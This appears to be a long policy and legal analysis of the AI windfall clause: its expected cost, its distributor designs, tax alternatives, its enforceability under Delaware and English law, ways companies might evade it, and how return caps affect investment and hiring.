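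One of the report's suggested variations would let firms with a better chance of a windfall promise less, since the same promise costs them more. This would be fair to the firms but would defeat much of the purpose, because those most likely to earn a windfall would give the least. To bring the cost for a firm with a 50% chance back down to $649 million, the clause would have to cut its yearly donation from $488 billion to under $10 billion, or 0.2% of its profits.

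O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a windfall clause can have a low cost to the firm without having a low benefit to everyone else. Shareholders are right to discount distant payments heavily, they say, but the public should not discount some of the harms in the same way. If a few shareholders gained lasting political power, for instance, the damage would be about as bad whether it began in 2040 or 2060. This argument is reasonable for harms of that kind but weaker for the money itself, since a government could also invest money today and have more to spend in 2060.

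The clause might not appear in a signatory's accounts at first. In a comment on *FHI Report*, the online forum post announcing the 2020 report, a reader called Ramiro argued that accountants would class the promise as a remote contingent liability, a possible debt so unlikely that international standards do not require a firm to disclose it. This would make signing easier, but investors might not see the cost in the accounts until a windfall had become likely. The low expected cost is also central to the report's answer to a separate question, whether directors may legally make such a promise.

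### Which companies would owe money now

In 2018, the year O'Keefe and colleagues used for comparison, gross world product was $85.8 trillion, so the first threshold was $85.8 billion. Only Saudi Aramco, the state-owned oil company, passed it, with earnings of about $111 billion, and it would have owed about $250 million. Apple, which earned $59.5 billion, would have owed nothing.

Both figures are profits after tax, although the report defines profits as income before tax. Apple's pre-tax profits of about $73 billion were still below the threshold.

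Several technology companies have since passed the 0.1% threshold, even though it has risen to $123.6 billion. According to their annual accounts, Alphabet, which owns Google, made about $159 billion before tax in 2025 and would owe about $350 million. Apple made about $133 billion in its 2025 financial year and would owe about $90 million. Microsoft made just under $124 billion, almost exactly the threshold. The chipmaker Nvidia earned about $120 billion after tax in the year to January 2026, so its pre-tax profits were also above the threshold.

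These donations would be very small for such companies. Alphabet's would be about 0.2% of its profits, well below the 1% that large American companies typically give anyway. A firm would need pre-tax profits of about $224 billion to owe $1 billion, the amount the OpenAI nonprofit pledged in March 2026. Alphabet's profits would have to grow almost eightfold to reach the 20% bracket.

The small payments were meant to let firms and distributors practice while little money was at stake. A firm that had already paid would also find it harder to argue later that the clause does not bind it. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed that a firm would spend years in the 1% bracket before earning a windfall. Alphabet, Apple and Nvidia are now in that bracket, so this trial period could have begun if any of them had signed.

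The profit-based formula is less effective for companies whose main business is developing AI. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in May 2026, but it expected to spend more than it took in until at least the end of the decade. A company like this can become very powerful, and make its shareholders very rich on paper, without owing any donations. Under a formula based on market value, it would owe donations sooner, but it would have to pay in shares or borrow the money.

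### Three ways to give the money away

A distributor might have hundreds of billions of dollars to spend every year. According to the report, it should spend the money effectively, account for its decisions, have broad public legitimacy and be acceptable to the firms that pay. An appendix sketches three designs for a distributor.

The **Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund** would be a panel of experts in fields such as public health and economics who would look for the projects that improve people's lives most per dollar. The main danger is that somebody corrupts or pressures the panel, so most of the details are safeguards. More than one manager would have to approve each grant. Managers would come from different countries and could not approve grants that mainly benefited their own. The fund could also limit the size of each grant, to reduce the damage from any one corrupt decision.

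The fund could also give an outside party a contractual right to monitor its managers and sue them if they misused the money. The report takes this idea, called "contract plaintiffs", from the law professor Geoffrey Manne. The arrangement addresses a weakness that mattered in OpenAI's case, where generally only two attorneys general could enforce the public's interest in the nonprofit. Unlike an attorney general, a contract plaintiff would not have to weigh the case against a state's other priorities, but someone would have to choose and pay the plaintiff.

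The **Windfall Trust** would make every living person, or every adult, an equal beneficiary. Its trustees could pay out cash or invest it for later generations, and they would owe legal duties to everyone. Several trusts could operate in different countries, with a way to cut off any that a government seized. The trust might also offer to buy the firm or its assets, which would return some of the money to the firm's investors.

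An equal share of a windfall would be small at first. If a firm earned 2% of GWP in 2026, its $258 billion donation would come to about $31 for each of the world's 8.2 billion people. Even at 10% of GWP, each person would get only about $270 a year. These sums would help people in extreme poverty but would not replace the wages of someone who lost a job to AI. If the trust paid only the poorest billion people, each would get $258 from the same donation, a large sum for somebody living on two or three dollars a day.

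The **AI for Good Fund** would use AI to work toward the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending poverty and hunger. An oversight body would fund teams called "pods", each covering a field such as health or infrastructure, and could split, merge or close them. Governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives might all sit on this body. One pod could pay people who had lost their jobs to do useful work that no market rewards, such as getting more education or helping in their communities.

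This third design gives the firm the largest role, since the pods would need AI systems and people who understand them. The firm could donate access to its AI instead of cash, but only if a pod asked for it. Someone would then have to price that access, and if the firm were the only supplier, it could set a high price and cancel much of its debt at little cost to itself.

O'Keefe and colleagues do not choose between the three designs and suggest that they could be combined. They argue against spending all the money on a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. GiveWell, an organization that compares charities, had found that deworming and malaria prevention did more good per dollar than cash. Individuals are also unlikely to pay for public goods that benefit everyone, such as basic research.

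All three designs give the money to a body outside the firm, but the report also considers giving firms some influence over the spending. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a critique of the proposal, argues that in practice a firm's managers would control the donations.

### Has anyone signed?

No major AI company is publicly known to have signed a windfall clause. When the report appeared in January 2020, its announcement said that work with OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and charities, would follow over the coming months. That May, AABoyles (2020) posted the question *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* on the forecasting site Metaculus, with a deadline of 2025. The 121 forecasters who answered ended up putting the chance at 1%, and the question resolved as "No" in February 2025.

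In a related forecast listed beside AABoyles's question, Metaculus users also gave a 1% chance that a windfall clause would have been activated five years after artificial general intelligence arrives. That could reflect doubts that any firm will sign, that any signatory will earn enough to activate the clause, or both.

The report estimated that signing the clause in 2020 would cost companies little. No company signed it, which suggests that cost was not the main obstacle. Companies may have seen little to gain from being first, or may not have wanted to commit before anyone had written a full contract or set up a distributor.

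The Windfall Trust, which shares its name with the second sketch, is an attempt to build the distributor first. It began inside the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology. The institute's staff biography, *Anna Yelizarova*, lists her as the initiative's leader. According to Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, a summary of a talk she gave, the trust would hold donated assets on behalf of all humanity. It would avoid the problem of tiny equal shares by paying a basic income to the poorest people first and gradually raising the minimum income worldwide.

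The group had not yet chosen the trust's legal form when Yelizarova gave the talk. Notes published by the Foresight Institute list as options a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust, companies in Gibraltar and Singapore, and a waqf (a permanent charitable endowment under Islamic law). The trust has to last for decades and be beyond the reach of any one government, and few legal forms were designed for that.

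By 2026 the Windfall Trust had become a separate organization. The Partnership on AI lists it as a nonprofit partner in an entry dated April 2, 2026. The trust has no publicly known signatory, so it has no windfall to distribute yet.

The largest related effort of 2026 was the OpenAI nonprofit's $1 billion pledge, which was partly meant to soften the effects of job losses caused by AI (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). The pledge addresses one of the problems the windfall clause was designed for, and the money is available now. But the nonprofit decides how much to give each year, whereas a windfall clause would require a firm to give more as its profits grew.

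### Should governments tax windfalls instead?

O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxes are more democratic than a voluntary clause and probably easier to enforce. Their main reply, in their 2019 paper, is that a clause is more feasible because it requires only the agreement of individual firms, while a major tax reform requires a political majority. The announcement's author added in a comment that a company policy is also more flexible than a law and easier to make permanent.

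This argument was stronger in 2020 than it is now, because six years later no company is known to have signed a windfall clause. Governments have not agreed to share a tax with the whole world either, and persuading a handful of firms may still be easier than persuading many governments.

The report also replies that a clause can send money across borders more easily than a national tax. In 2016 the United States spent only 1.2% of its federal budget on foreign aid, although money can do far more good in poorer countries. The report cites an estimate that American health officials consider $50,000 a good price for one extra year of healthy life, while some programs in poor countries can provide one for $100.

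That 500-fold difference would not hold for a whole windfall. At $100 each, $258 billion would buy 2.6 billion healthy years, or almost one for every three people alive, and the cheapest opportunities would run out long before the money did. Even so, a global distributor would probably do much more good per dollar than a national treasury. If a government could spend the money better, the distributor could give it the money.

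It is unclear whether a clause would make taxes less likely. The report lists protection from heavy taxation among the benefits of signing, but also says the clause is not intended to stop governments from taxing windfalls. Larks, a forum user, objected that these two claims seemed to conflict. The announcement's author replied that a clause cannot legally prevent a tax but would probably reduce the demand for one.

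The public could end up with less money if a windfall donation persuades a government not to tax the firm. Suppose a firm earns $2.47 trillion, or 2% of gross world product, and its donation of $258 billion persuades its home government to drop an extra 15% tax that would have raised $371 billion. People in that country would lose heavily, although people elsewhere would gain. Someone who cares about the world's poor might still prefer the clause, but most voters in the home country probably would not.

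The report also considers a fund that would buy shares in AI companies for the public and pass on the dividends. Everyone would get a vote as well as money, and payments would not have to wait for a windfall. But buying large stakes would be very expensive, and boards often have defenses against anyone trying to acquire more than 10% or 15% of a company. A windfall clause needs no money up front, because the firm pledges profits it has not yet made.

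### When tax and donation add up to more than 100%

An addendum to *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* points out that a firm could owe more in taxes and windfall donations combined than it earned. This is possible because the clause takes a share of pre-tax profits, and US law usually lets a company deduct donations only up to 10% of its taxable income. The essay treats this as a curiosity, but governments might well raise taxes sharply if one company took a large share of the world's income.

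Suppose a firm's profits reach 20% of gross world product and the government taxes them at 75%. For every $100 of profit, the firm owes the distributor $34. It can deduct $10 of that from its taxable profit, so it pays $67.50 in tax on the remaining $90. The two payments total $101.50.

Taxes and the donation could together exceed a firm's profits only in extreme cases. A firm earning 2% of GWP donates about 10% of its profits, so the tax rate would have to be above 99%. But the combined burden could matter well before it reached 100% of profits. Larks gave the example of an investment that returns 20% before tax. After a 25% tax and the top bracket's 50% donation, the investor keeps only 5%. In the 20% bracket, the investor would keep 11%.

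The essay suggests calculating the donation from after-tax profits. The tax and donation together could then never exceed the firm's profits, but the donation would be much smaller, because the lower profit figure would also put the firm in lower donation brackets. Ignoring deductions, the firm with profits of 20% of GWP would have 5% of GWP left after the 75% tax, and its donation would fall from 34% of its pre-tax profits to 4%. Even at today's US tax rate of 21%, a firm earning 2% of GWP would donate about 6% of its pre-tax profits instead of 10%.

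O'Keefe and colleagues (2019) suggest a better solution, which is to excuse a firm from part of its donation if the donation and taxes together exceed a reasonable limit. Donations would then fall only when taxes were very high. The contract would have to state the limit as a number, such as 80% of pre-tax profits, because a firm with trillions of dollars at stake would have a strong incentive to dispute what "reasonable" means.

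## Could a court make a company honour a windfall clause?

No court has yet ruled on a windfall clause, so lawyers have to argue from existing rules about whether directors may sign one, whether it then binds the company, and what a court would order if the company broke it. Existing law mostly supports the directors' right to sign and the clause's binding force, but it offers much less help after a breach.

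### May directors sign?

The directors of a for-profit company cannot give its money away however they like. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on the law of Delaware, where more large American companies are incorporated than in any other state. Delaware companies may donate to charity if their directors believe the gift serves the company, and the benefit can be intangible, such as goodwill. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a decision that informed and disinterested directors made in good faith, even if it turned out badly.

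A gift must also be "reasonable". As a rough guide, Delaware courts look at the federal tax deduction for corporate donations, which is capped at 10% of taxable income. Under the report's illustrative rates, a donation would pass 10% of pre-tax profits once those profits exceeded about 1.9% of gross world product (GWP), or $2.4 trillion in 2026.

The precedents concern far smaller gifts. In *A.P. Smith v. Barlow* (1953), New Jersey's highest court upheld a manufacturer's gift of $1,500 to Princeton University. The closest Delaware case, *Sullivan v. Hammer*, concerned an oil company's donations to a museum, which the parties valued at either 7% or 15–17% of the company's net income. The court did not decide which figure was right, but found the donations "within the range of reasonableness", and the state's supreme court agreed. But the judge was approving a settlement, so he had to decide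 only whether the shareholders' claims were weak enough to justify settling. O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern case in which an American court had struck down a corporate gift.

None of these cases resembles a donation of $258 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues argue in their 2019 paper that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the directors signed it, not by the eventual bill. They compare it to stock options. In 2005, when Facebook had recently been worth about $100 million, it granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a large block of options. They report that he used them in 2012 and 2013 to buy 120 million shares at six cents each, for a gain of over $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for a $100 million company, but the options were probably reasonable when Facebook granted them.

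The comparison with stock options works well on timing but less well on what the company gets in return. Options pay people for work the company needs, while a windfall clause brings goodwill, easier recruitment and perhaps protection from harsher taxes.

The argument also weakens as a windfall becomes more likely. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this in an appendix, writing that signing would not breach directors' duties "unless windfall profits were imminent". They cite *In re Tyson Foods* (2007), among other cases, for the principle that a decision should be judged by the circumstances when it was made. In that case, shareholders alleged that Tyson's directors had granted options shortly before releasing good news that would raise the share price, and the judge let the claim proceed. Directors who signed a windfall clause while privately expecting a windfall could face a similar complaint,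 because the promise was already expensive when they made it.

The problem may already exist for the leading AI companies. Suppose a company is worth $852 billion, OpenAI's valuation in May 2026, and half of that value comes from the chance of earning profits of around 2% of GWP. The clause would take about a tenth of those profits, so signing would cost shareholders roughly $43 billion. Directors could no longer call the cost trivial and would have to argue that the benefits were worth as much. A court would probably still defer to them, but the case would be much closer than in 2020. Directors of a public benefit corporation such as OpenAI Group have more discretion, because shareholders are not their only concern.

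English law is more permissive. Bridge, then a law student, planned to examine seven legal systems descended from English law in *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause*, but he shelved the project in 2023. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, his analysis of the first of the seven, found little difficulty with a company signing a windfall clause. An English court overrules directors only if they acted in bad faith or made a decision no reasonable director could have made. Directors must also consider the long-term consequences of their decisions and the company's effect on the environment, which makes a public-spirited promise easier to defend.

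Bridge saw a small risk that competition law would void the clauses. If many AI companies signed and encouraged rivals to join, the British regulator might treat this as coordination that reduces competition. The companies could then also face fines of up to 10% of worldwide sales. Bridge pointed out that a government hoping to tax or nationalize the windfall might welcome such a ruling, and that the company might not fight it. A company with profits of 2% of GWP and a profit margin of 20% could be fined up to $1.24 trillion, nearly five years of donations. A regulator that wanted to end the clause could choose a much smaller fine.

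To reduce this risk, Bridge advises signatories not to publicize the clause heavily. This advice conflicts with the case for signing, since public goodwill is one of the main benefits directors would cite to justify signing.

### Would the promise bind the company?

Courts generally enforce a promise if the other side gave something in return, which lawyers call consideration. The consideration can be tiny, and Bridge gives the example of a $1 payment. The distributor could also promise to run charitable programs or publicize the donation.

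Even a promise of a pure gift can bind an American company. The *Restatement of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, treats charitable pledges as binding without proof that the charity relied on them. In one of its examples, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five installments and dies after paying two, and the estate owes the rest. California and New York do require the charity to have acted on the pledge, but O’Keefe and colleagues think setting up a distributor would meet that requirement.

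In England, a company can make a promised gift legally binding by signing a deed, a formal type of document. But a court will not order someone to carry out a promise if they received nothing in return, so the distributor should still pay the company a token sum.

The terms must also be definite. O'Keefe, in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* (2019), describes a case where an author and a publisher had promised to use their "best efforts" to agree on a new contract. The court refused to enforce the promise because the contract gave no standard for measuring those efforts. A promise to donate "a fair share" of AI profits could fail for the same reason. The windfall function avoids this problem because it gives a specific amount to donate.

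Delaware's time limits on lawsuits strongly favour signing a windfall clause early. Shareholders who think a contract breached the directors' duties normally have three years from signing to sue. In *Kahn v. Seaboard*, a company had agreed in 1986 to charter seven ships for ten years, and a shareholder sued in 1990. He argued that each year's performance was a new wrong. The court disagreed, because any wrong had happened when the company took on the obligation. If a company signed a windfall clause in 2027 and first owed large payments in 2045, shareholders who sued then would be about 15 years too late.

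Even a shareholder who sued in time might be unable to stop the payments, because Delaware judges weigh the harm an order would do to innocent outsiders. In the *El Paso* merger case, the judge thought the shareholders would probably win on the merits, but refused to rewrite the merger agreement because the buyer had never accepted the terms they wanted. The main exception O'Keefe and colleagues found is *Revlon*, where a court blocked a bidder's contractual rights after the bidder had helped to shut out a rival. This is a legal reason to make the distributor independent of the company, since a court would be less likely to see it as an innocent outsider if the company's own executives ran it.

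The company might instead argue that advanced AI had changed the world so much that the promise no longer applied. American courts excuse a party when an event destroys a basic assumption of the contract, but the standard is strict. In one standard example, a shipowner agrees to carry wheat from Texas to Iran for a fixed price, and then the Suez Canal closes, lengthening the voyage from 10,000 miles to 13,000. The shipowner must still deliver at the agreed price. Enormous AI profits would be an even weaker excuse, because the parties to a windfall clause planned for them. The defense would be more plausible if a government had taken most of the profits.

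### What would a court order?

A windfall clause is easiest to enforce when a company reports windfall profits and then refuses to pay. The distributor can find the amount owed in the company's accounts. Under *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), English courts compensate for losses that both sides had in mind when they signed. The parties to a windfall clause had these payments in mind. In comments below his introduction, Bridge and a reader agreed that the rule works well here.

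A breach before the windfall arrives is much harder to remedy. If a company sells its most promising technology in violation of the contract, for example, the distributor has lost only a chance of future donations. English courts can award damages for a lost chance, but not if it is only "remote speculation".

Suppose the donations would be worth $1 trillion today if the windfall were certain, but its true chance is 30%. The distributor's expected loss is then $300 billion. A judge who puts the chance at 1% would award $10 billion, and a judge who finds the windfall too speculative would award nothing. To prove a higher chance, the distributor would need the company's technical records and private forecasts, which the company would have strong reason to hide. If the windfall arrives before the case ends, the distributor's position improves, though courts usually value a loss as of the date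 of the breach.

The alternative to damages is specific performance, an order to do what the contract requires. Courts grant it at their discretion, and usually only when money would not be an adequate substitute. A windfall clause is a promise to pay money, so a judge may consider damages enough. An English court also will not normally order specific performance if that would force the company to break a contract with someone who dealt with it in good faith. If an honest buyer has already bought the technology, the distributor probably cannot undo the sale.

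For these reasons, Bridge wrote of a "de facto absence of remedies" and thought the clause could be practically unenforceable in England. That goes too far for payments that are already due, but it seems right for breaches before the windfall. American law would not obviously do better for those breaches, because American courts also require a party to prove its losses with reasonable certainty.

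### When breaking the promise pays

Lawyers and economists use the term "efficient breach" when breaking a contract costs less than keeping it. Let D be the donation the company owes, p the chance that a court eventually makes it pay, and L its legal costs. If only money matters, the company keeps its promise when

D < pD + L.

So the company gains by refusing whenever (1 − p)D exceeds L. A company with profits of 2% of GWP owes $258 billion (D). Suppose that fighting the case costs $1 billion (L).

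| Chance that a court makes it pay | Expected cost of refusing | Result of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $130 billion | Gains $128 billion |
| 90% | $233.2 billion | Gains $24.8 billion |
| 99% | $256.4 billion | Gains $1.6 billion |
| 99.9% | $258.7 billion | Loses $0.7 billion |

The company is better off paying than fighting in court only if the chance that the court would enforce the clause is above about 99.6%. No lawyer could promise that for such an unusual contract. The problem grows with the donation, because legal costs do not rise in proportion. If the company owed only $1 billion and the case cost $100 million, it would be better off paying whenever the chance was above 90%.

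In standard economic theory, breach is efficient when the party breaking the contract can fully compensate the other and still be better off. Here, the company gains because the distributor may receive no compensation, so the breach is efficient only from the company's point of view.

The formula also leaves out reputation. At a 90% chance of losing in court, the company expects to gain $24.8 billion by refusing, which is about 1% of its $2.47 trillion in profits. If angry customers, staff and governments cost it more than that, it should pay. A consumer business with strong rivals could easily lose 1% of its profits over a scandal, but a monopoly might not.

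Legal doubt would cost the beneficiaries money even if nobody went to trial. With a 90% chance of winning, the distributor could expect about $232 billion from a lawsuit before its own costs, so it might reasonably settle for that and give up the remaining $26 billion. O'Keefe warns more generally that if one side gains bargaining power after signing, the other may not get such favorable terms again. He suggests a contract could make the stronger side pay heavily if renegotiation fails.

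### Ways around the clause

A company might also avoid the donation by booking its profits in a subsidiary, parent or sister company that had never signed the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues propose binding the parent company and counting the profits of every subsidiary, wherever it earned them. That should stop the simplest versions of this, but the founders and investors could still set up a separate company, because the contract does not bind them personally.

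Paying the profits out as dividends would not help the company avoid its obligation, because the formula counts profits before dividends. Delaware companies must also take their debts into account before paying shareholders. A reader of Bridge's introduction suggested that the company could instead buy assets from its shareholders at inflated prices. Bridge replied that shareholders were unlikely to own anything large enough, so a court would see the bad faith. But many smaller purchases, or very generous pay for employees who also own shares, would be harder to challenge.

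Accounting rules leave more room for a company to keep its reported profits low. The 2020 report leaves the choice of accounting methods for later, partly so that the clause doesn't penalize companies for reinvesting. Under American rules, a company deducts most research spending from its profits at once but spreads the cost of a data center over several years. A company that spent heavily on research could therefore report modest profits for a long time while its value soared. The contract could lock in the accounting rules in force on the day of signing, but rules from the 2020s may suit a company badly in 2060.

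Selling the technology to a company that has not signed looks like the most dangerous way to avoid the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that shareholders would not gain from such a sale, because the clause would treat the price as profit and they would lose money unless the buyer paid at least what the technology was worth to the seller. This reasoning is sound for a cash sale at full value.

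It fails when a company sells a business unit early in exchange for shares. In an example from the same reader, a well-informed shareholder believes that one unit has a 30% chance of triggering the clause soon, but few others know this. The shareholder pushes the company to sell the unit to a second company for that company's shares, and to pass them on to its own shareholders.

If the unit sells for $100 billion and the first company has no other profits, the company owes nothing, because donations start at $123.6 billion. If the windfall comes, the same shareholders collect it through their new shares. The directors' duties do not prevent the sale, since it is good for shareholders. The distributor would have to prove that the unit was worth far more than $100 billion at a time when hardly anybody believed it.

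A signatory could also move its headquarters and assets abroad. The contract would still bind it, but the distributor would need a court willing to enforce the judgment and with jurisdiction over enough of the company's property to cover it.

### Can better drafting fix this?

One option is expert determination, in which the contract sends disputes to specialists whose decision binds both sides. A panel that understood AI would be less likely than a judge to dismiss a 30% chance as speculation. But the company would push for skeptical experts, and it would always know more about its own technology than they did. O'Keefe advises against naming experts long in advance, because they may die, retire or develop conflicts of interest. Naming an institution to choose them is safer.

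Another weakness of expert decisions is that the winner may have to sue to enforce them. Arbitration, a private alternative to a trial, produces awards that courts can enforce directly, and an international treaty extends this across borders. Arbitration therefore seems better suited to a company that might move abroad, but the chance of a windfall would still be difficult to estimate.

The contract could also include a "basis clause", in which both sides agree that a windfall is a realistic possibility. The company could not then tell a court that the distributor's loss was too speculative. An English judge might strike out the clause as a penalty if it forced the company to pay a sum out of all proportion to the distributor's legitimate interest. The clause would also be awkward for the directors, who need to tell shareholders that a windfall is so unlikely that the promise costs almost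 nothing. Both statements can be true, since a 1% chance is small but not negligible. A company could state the probability in the contract, but that figure would probably also limit the damages it owed later.

Bridge would add duties of good faith. American law implies such a duty into contracts, but English judges have often read even explicit ones narrowly. He therefore recommends stating the clause's purpose at the start of the contract and banning specific maneuvers. For example, the company might have to give the distributor a day's notice before exchanging rights in its technology for shares. The distributor could then ask a court to stop the deal before an honest buyer had acquired anything. This looks like one of the most useful repairs because nobody has to estimate the chance of a windfall, although a distributor with one day to react would need lawyers on standby. Bridge also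 advises an English company to choose another country's law to govern the contract.

A promise of shares may be easier to enforce than a promise of cash, because English courts treat some shares as unique and are more willing to order a company to hand them over. As a shareholder, the distributor could also sue over transactions that treated it unfairly. But what the distributor receives can depend heavily on when it becomes a shareholder. If it already owns 10% of the company when the company sells the business unit, it gets 10% of the buyer's shares alongside the other shareholders. If it holds bonds that turn into shares only after a windfall, it gets nothing, because the windfall happens at another company.

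So shares close this gap only if the company issues them at the start, as OpenAI did for its nonprofit in 2025. This is expensive, and it gives up the feature that made the windfall clause easy to sign. It also needs the approval of existing shareholders, and the default rules in England require 75% of the votes to create a new class of shares. Even then, the distributor would need protection against new shares that ranked ahead of its own. O’Keefe and colleagues suggest allowing such shares so that signatories can still raise money, but a company could also use them to reduce what the distributor receives.

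Small early payments, which the 2020 proposal already includes, would help less. If years of payments settled arguments about accounting and raised the chance of enforcement from 90% to 95%, the gain from refusing to pay $258 billion would fall from $24.8 billion to $11.9 billion, which is still a very large incentive.

### A company too powerful to sue

All these repairs assume that courts still work normally. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company with windfall profits could outspend any opponent, use its own AI to find loopholes, or bribe and threaten judges, witnesses and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts with a wide reach and a strong record of enforcement, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court.

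The legal fees are the easiest of these to arrange, and the company could pay them into a separate fund at signing. Access to its AI would be worth more, but the company would have to hand over its best system to an opponent during a dispute, and the distributor might need a court order to get it.

A government could still overpower almost any company, since it controls the police, the courts and the company's license to operate. But the company's home government may not want to enforce a windfall clause. A global distributor would send most of the money abroad, while the government could tax that money if the clause failed. The distributor would be asking the country's courts to help move hundreds of billions of dollars a year abroad, against the wishes of the country's largest company and possibly its government.

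## How do limits on returns affect investment, hiring and spending?

A limit on returns affects a company long before anyone enforces it in court. Investors decide whether to accept it before they invest, and job candidates before they join. Managers decide what to do with the money that investors can no longer receive.

### What a cap does to an investor's expected return

Startup investors expect most of their investments to fail and rely on a few very large successes. Suppose an early investor in an AI company faces the odds below. Each payout is a multiple of the sum invested.

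| Chance | Payout with no cap | With a 100-fold cap | With a 10-fold cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 9% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.9% | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Average | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

If investors are paid after ten years, an average payout of 3.2 times the investment is a return of about 12% a year. The 100-fold cap reduces this to just under 9%, and the 10-fold cap reduces it to about 3.4%, which is a poor return on an investment with a 70% chance of total loss.

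The 100-fold cap lowers the return in only one case out of 1,000, but that case supplies almost a third of the uncapped average. If the best outcome paid 200 times the investment instead of 1,000, the cap would lower the average only from 2.4 to 2.3. How much a high cap reduces the average return therefore depends mostly on how large the very best returns could be, which is also the hardest thing to estimate.

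A company can make up for a high cap by selling its shares more cheaply. In this example, a 41% discount would bring the average return under the 100-fold cap back to 3.2 times the investment. No discount could do this under the 10-fold cap, because an investor with a 30% chance of any payout can average at most three times the investment.

Now suppose the company does well and a later investor buys in at a much higher price. This investor has a 40% chance of losing everything, a 40% chance of breaking even, a 15% chance of getting back five times the investment and a 5% chance of getting back 20 times.

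| Cap | Early investor's average | Later investor's average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 2.15 |
| 100-fold | 2.3 | 2.15 |
| 10-fold | 1.4 | 1.65 |
| 5-fold | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The same cap multiple costs the later investor less, because the company has less growth left. But OpenAI gave later investors lower multiples, and a cap of five times the investment cuts the later investor's average return by about a third. This helps explain why OpenAI's later investors pressed for ordinary shares.

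A cap can also be a fixed dollar amount per share, with the company donating any dividends above it, as O'Keefe and colleagues mention. If the limit is $100, someone who paid $1 for a share can receive up to 100 times the investment in dividends, but someone who later pays $40 for the same share can receive only 2.5 times. The limit could easily deter the second investor even if it hardly bothered the first.

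Caps also change which projects investors prefer. Suppose one project has a 20% chance of returning ten times its cost, and another has a 1% chance of returning 1,000 times. Without a cap, the second is worth five times as much on average. Under a 100-fold cap, it is worth half as much to investors as the first. A nonprofit entitled to everything above the cap would still prefer the second project.

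### Would capital move to firms that have not signed?

A windfall clause has no fixed ceiling, but it also takes money from the best outcomes. O'Keefe and colleagues call it a "valid concern" that investors would prefer firms without a clause. Signatories would then find it harder to compete, and a socially minded firm would be less likely to come out ahead. (Whether the clause would make the competition itself safer is a separate question.)

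Investors can, however, pay less for their shares instead of leaving. In the earlier example of an $852 billion company that gets half its value from a possible windfall, the clause lowers the value of the shares by about 5%. A block of shares that would otherwise sell for $110 billion, the amount OpenAI raised in February 2026, would sell for about $104.5 billion. New investors would get their usual return, and the existing owners would bear the cost.

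Losing $5.5 billion would hurt a company that competes on computing power, but probably would not determine which company wins. The loss grows as a windfall becomes more likely. If 90% of the company's value came from the chance of earning 5% of GWP, the clause would reduce the share price by almost 15%, so the same block of shares would raise about $94 billion.

In reply, O'Keefe and colleagues point to a version of the clause in which the firm donates shares instead of cash. The firm could then sell new preferred shares with a stronger claim to windfall profits than the distributor's shares, so new investors would not lose money to the clause. They admit this is harder to arrange, since the firm might have to amend its charter.

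Paying in shares instead of cash does not solve the problem by itself. A firm that owes $258 billion can sell that amount of new shares and donate the proceeds, which dilutes its investors just as much as giving the shares to the distributor. Ordinary preferred shares do not help much either, because they mainly protect investors when a company does badly, while the clause costs investors money only when the company does extremely well.

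The proposal works only if new shares are exempt from the clause, but that exemption lets the firm escape most of its promise. Suppose a firm with 100 shares signs the clause and later issues 300 exempt ones. The clause now covers a quarter of its profits, so the top rate falls from 50% to 12.5% of each extra dollar of profit. The firm could reduce this further by buying back the original shares. A startup that sells new shares every year or two and also pays its staff in shares would dilute the clause without intending to.

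A better version would give the distributor a fixed block of low-ranking shares at the start and limit how far the firm may dilute them. But new investors would then have to share any windfall with the distributor, so they would again pay less for their shares. The firm cannot fully protect new investors without weakening the promise. The best answer to the objection that the clause would drive capital away is that the cost is small as long as a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates bad incentives.

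The clause could also discourage a signatory from investing its own money. O'Keefe and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that higher corporate taxes reduce investment, although economists dispute by how much, and they expect the clause to have a similar effect. They argue that this might be acceptable because a firm with windfall profits has already been well rewarded, the public helped pay for the research behind AI, and some innovation harms people who have no say in it.

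The effect on investment would depend on when accounting rules let a firm deduct its costs. Suppose a firm in the 20% bracket spends $100 on research and earns $110 the next year. If it deducts the cost at once, its donation falls by $20 in the first year and rises by $22 in the second. Shareholders in effect pay $80 and receive $88, the same 10% return as without the clause. If the firm instead spends the $100 on equipment that also earns $110, but can deduct the cost only in the second year, shareholders pay $100 and receive $108, a return of 8%. So the clause would discourage spending on data centers more than spending on research.

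### Can a social commitment make up for capped pay?

A cap reduces the expected payout on staff equity, as it does for investors. Suppose an engineer can choose between $2 million of units with a 10-fold cap (the multiple reported for OpenAI's staff) and $2 million of a rival's ordinary shares. With the same odds as the early investor, the units would pay $2.8 million on average and the shares $6.4 million. The capped company would have to offer about $4.6 million of units to match its rival.

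The cap also weakens employees' incentive to stay. An employee whose units are already worth nine times their starting value can gain only another 11%, while a new colleague's units can still grow tenfold, because their cap is based on the current value. The most experienced people would therefore have the least to lose by moving to a rival.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a windfall clause could make hiring easier, because many AI researchers want to work for a responsible company. They cite Nyborg and Zhang's *Is corporate social responsibility associated with lower wages?* (2011), in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% less than firms with a poor one. The study gives their argument much weaker support than that figure suggests.

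Nyborg and Zhang combined Norwegian wage records for about 109,000 full-time employees with surveys of students and young professionals. Respondents chose up to five ideal employers and ticked the qualities they associated with each. A firm's score was the share of respondents choosing it who ticked "corporate social responsibility".

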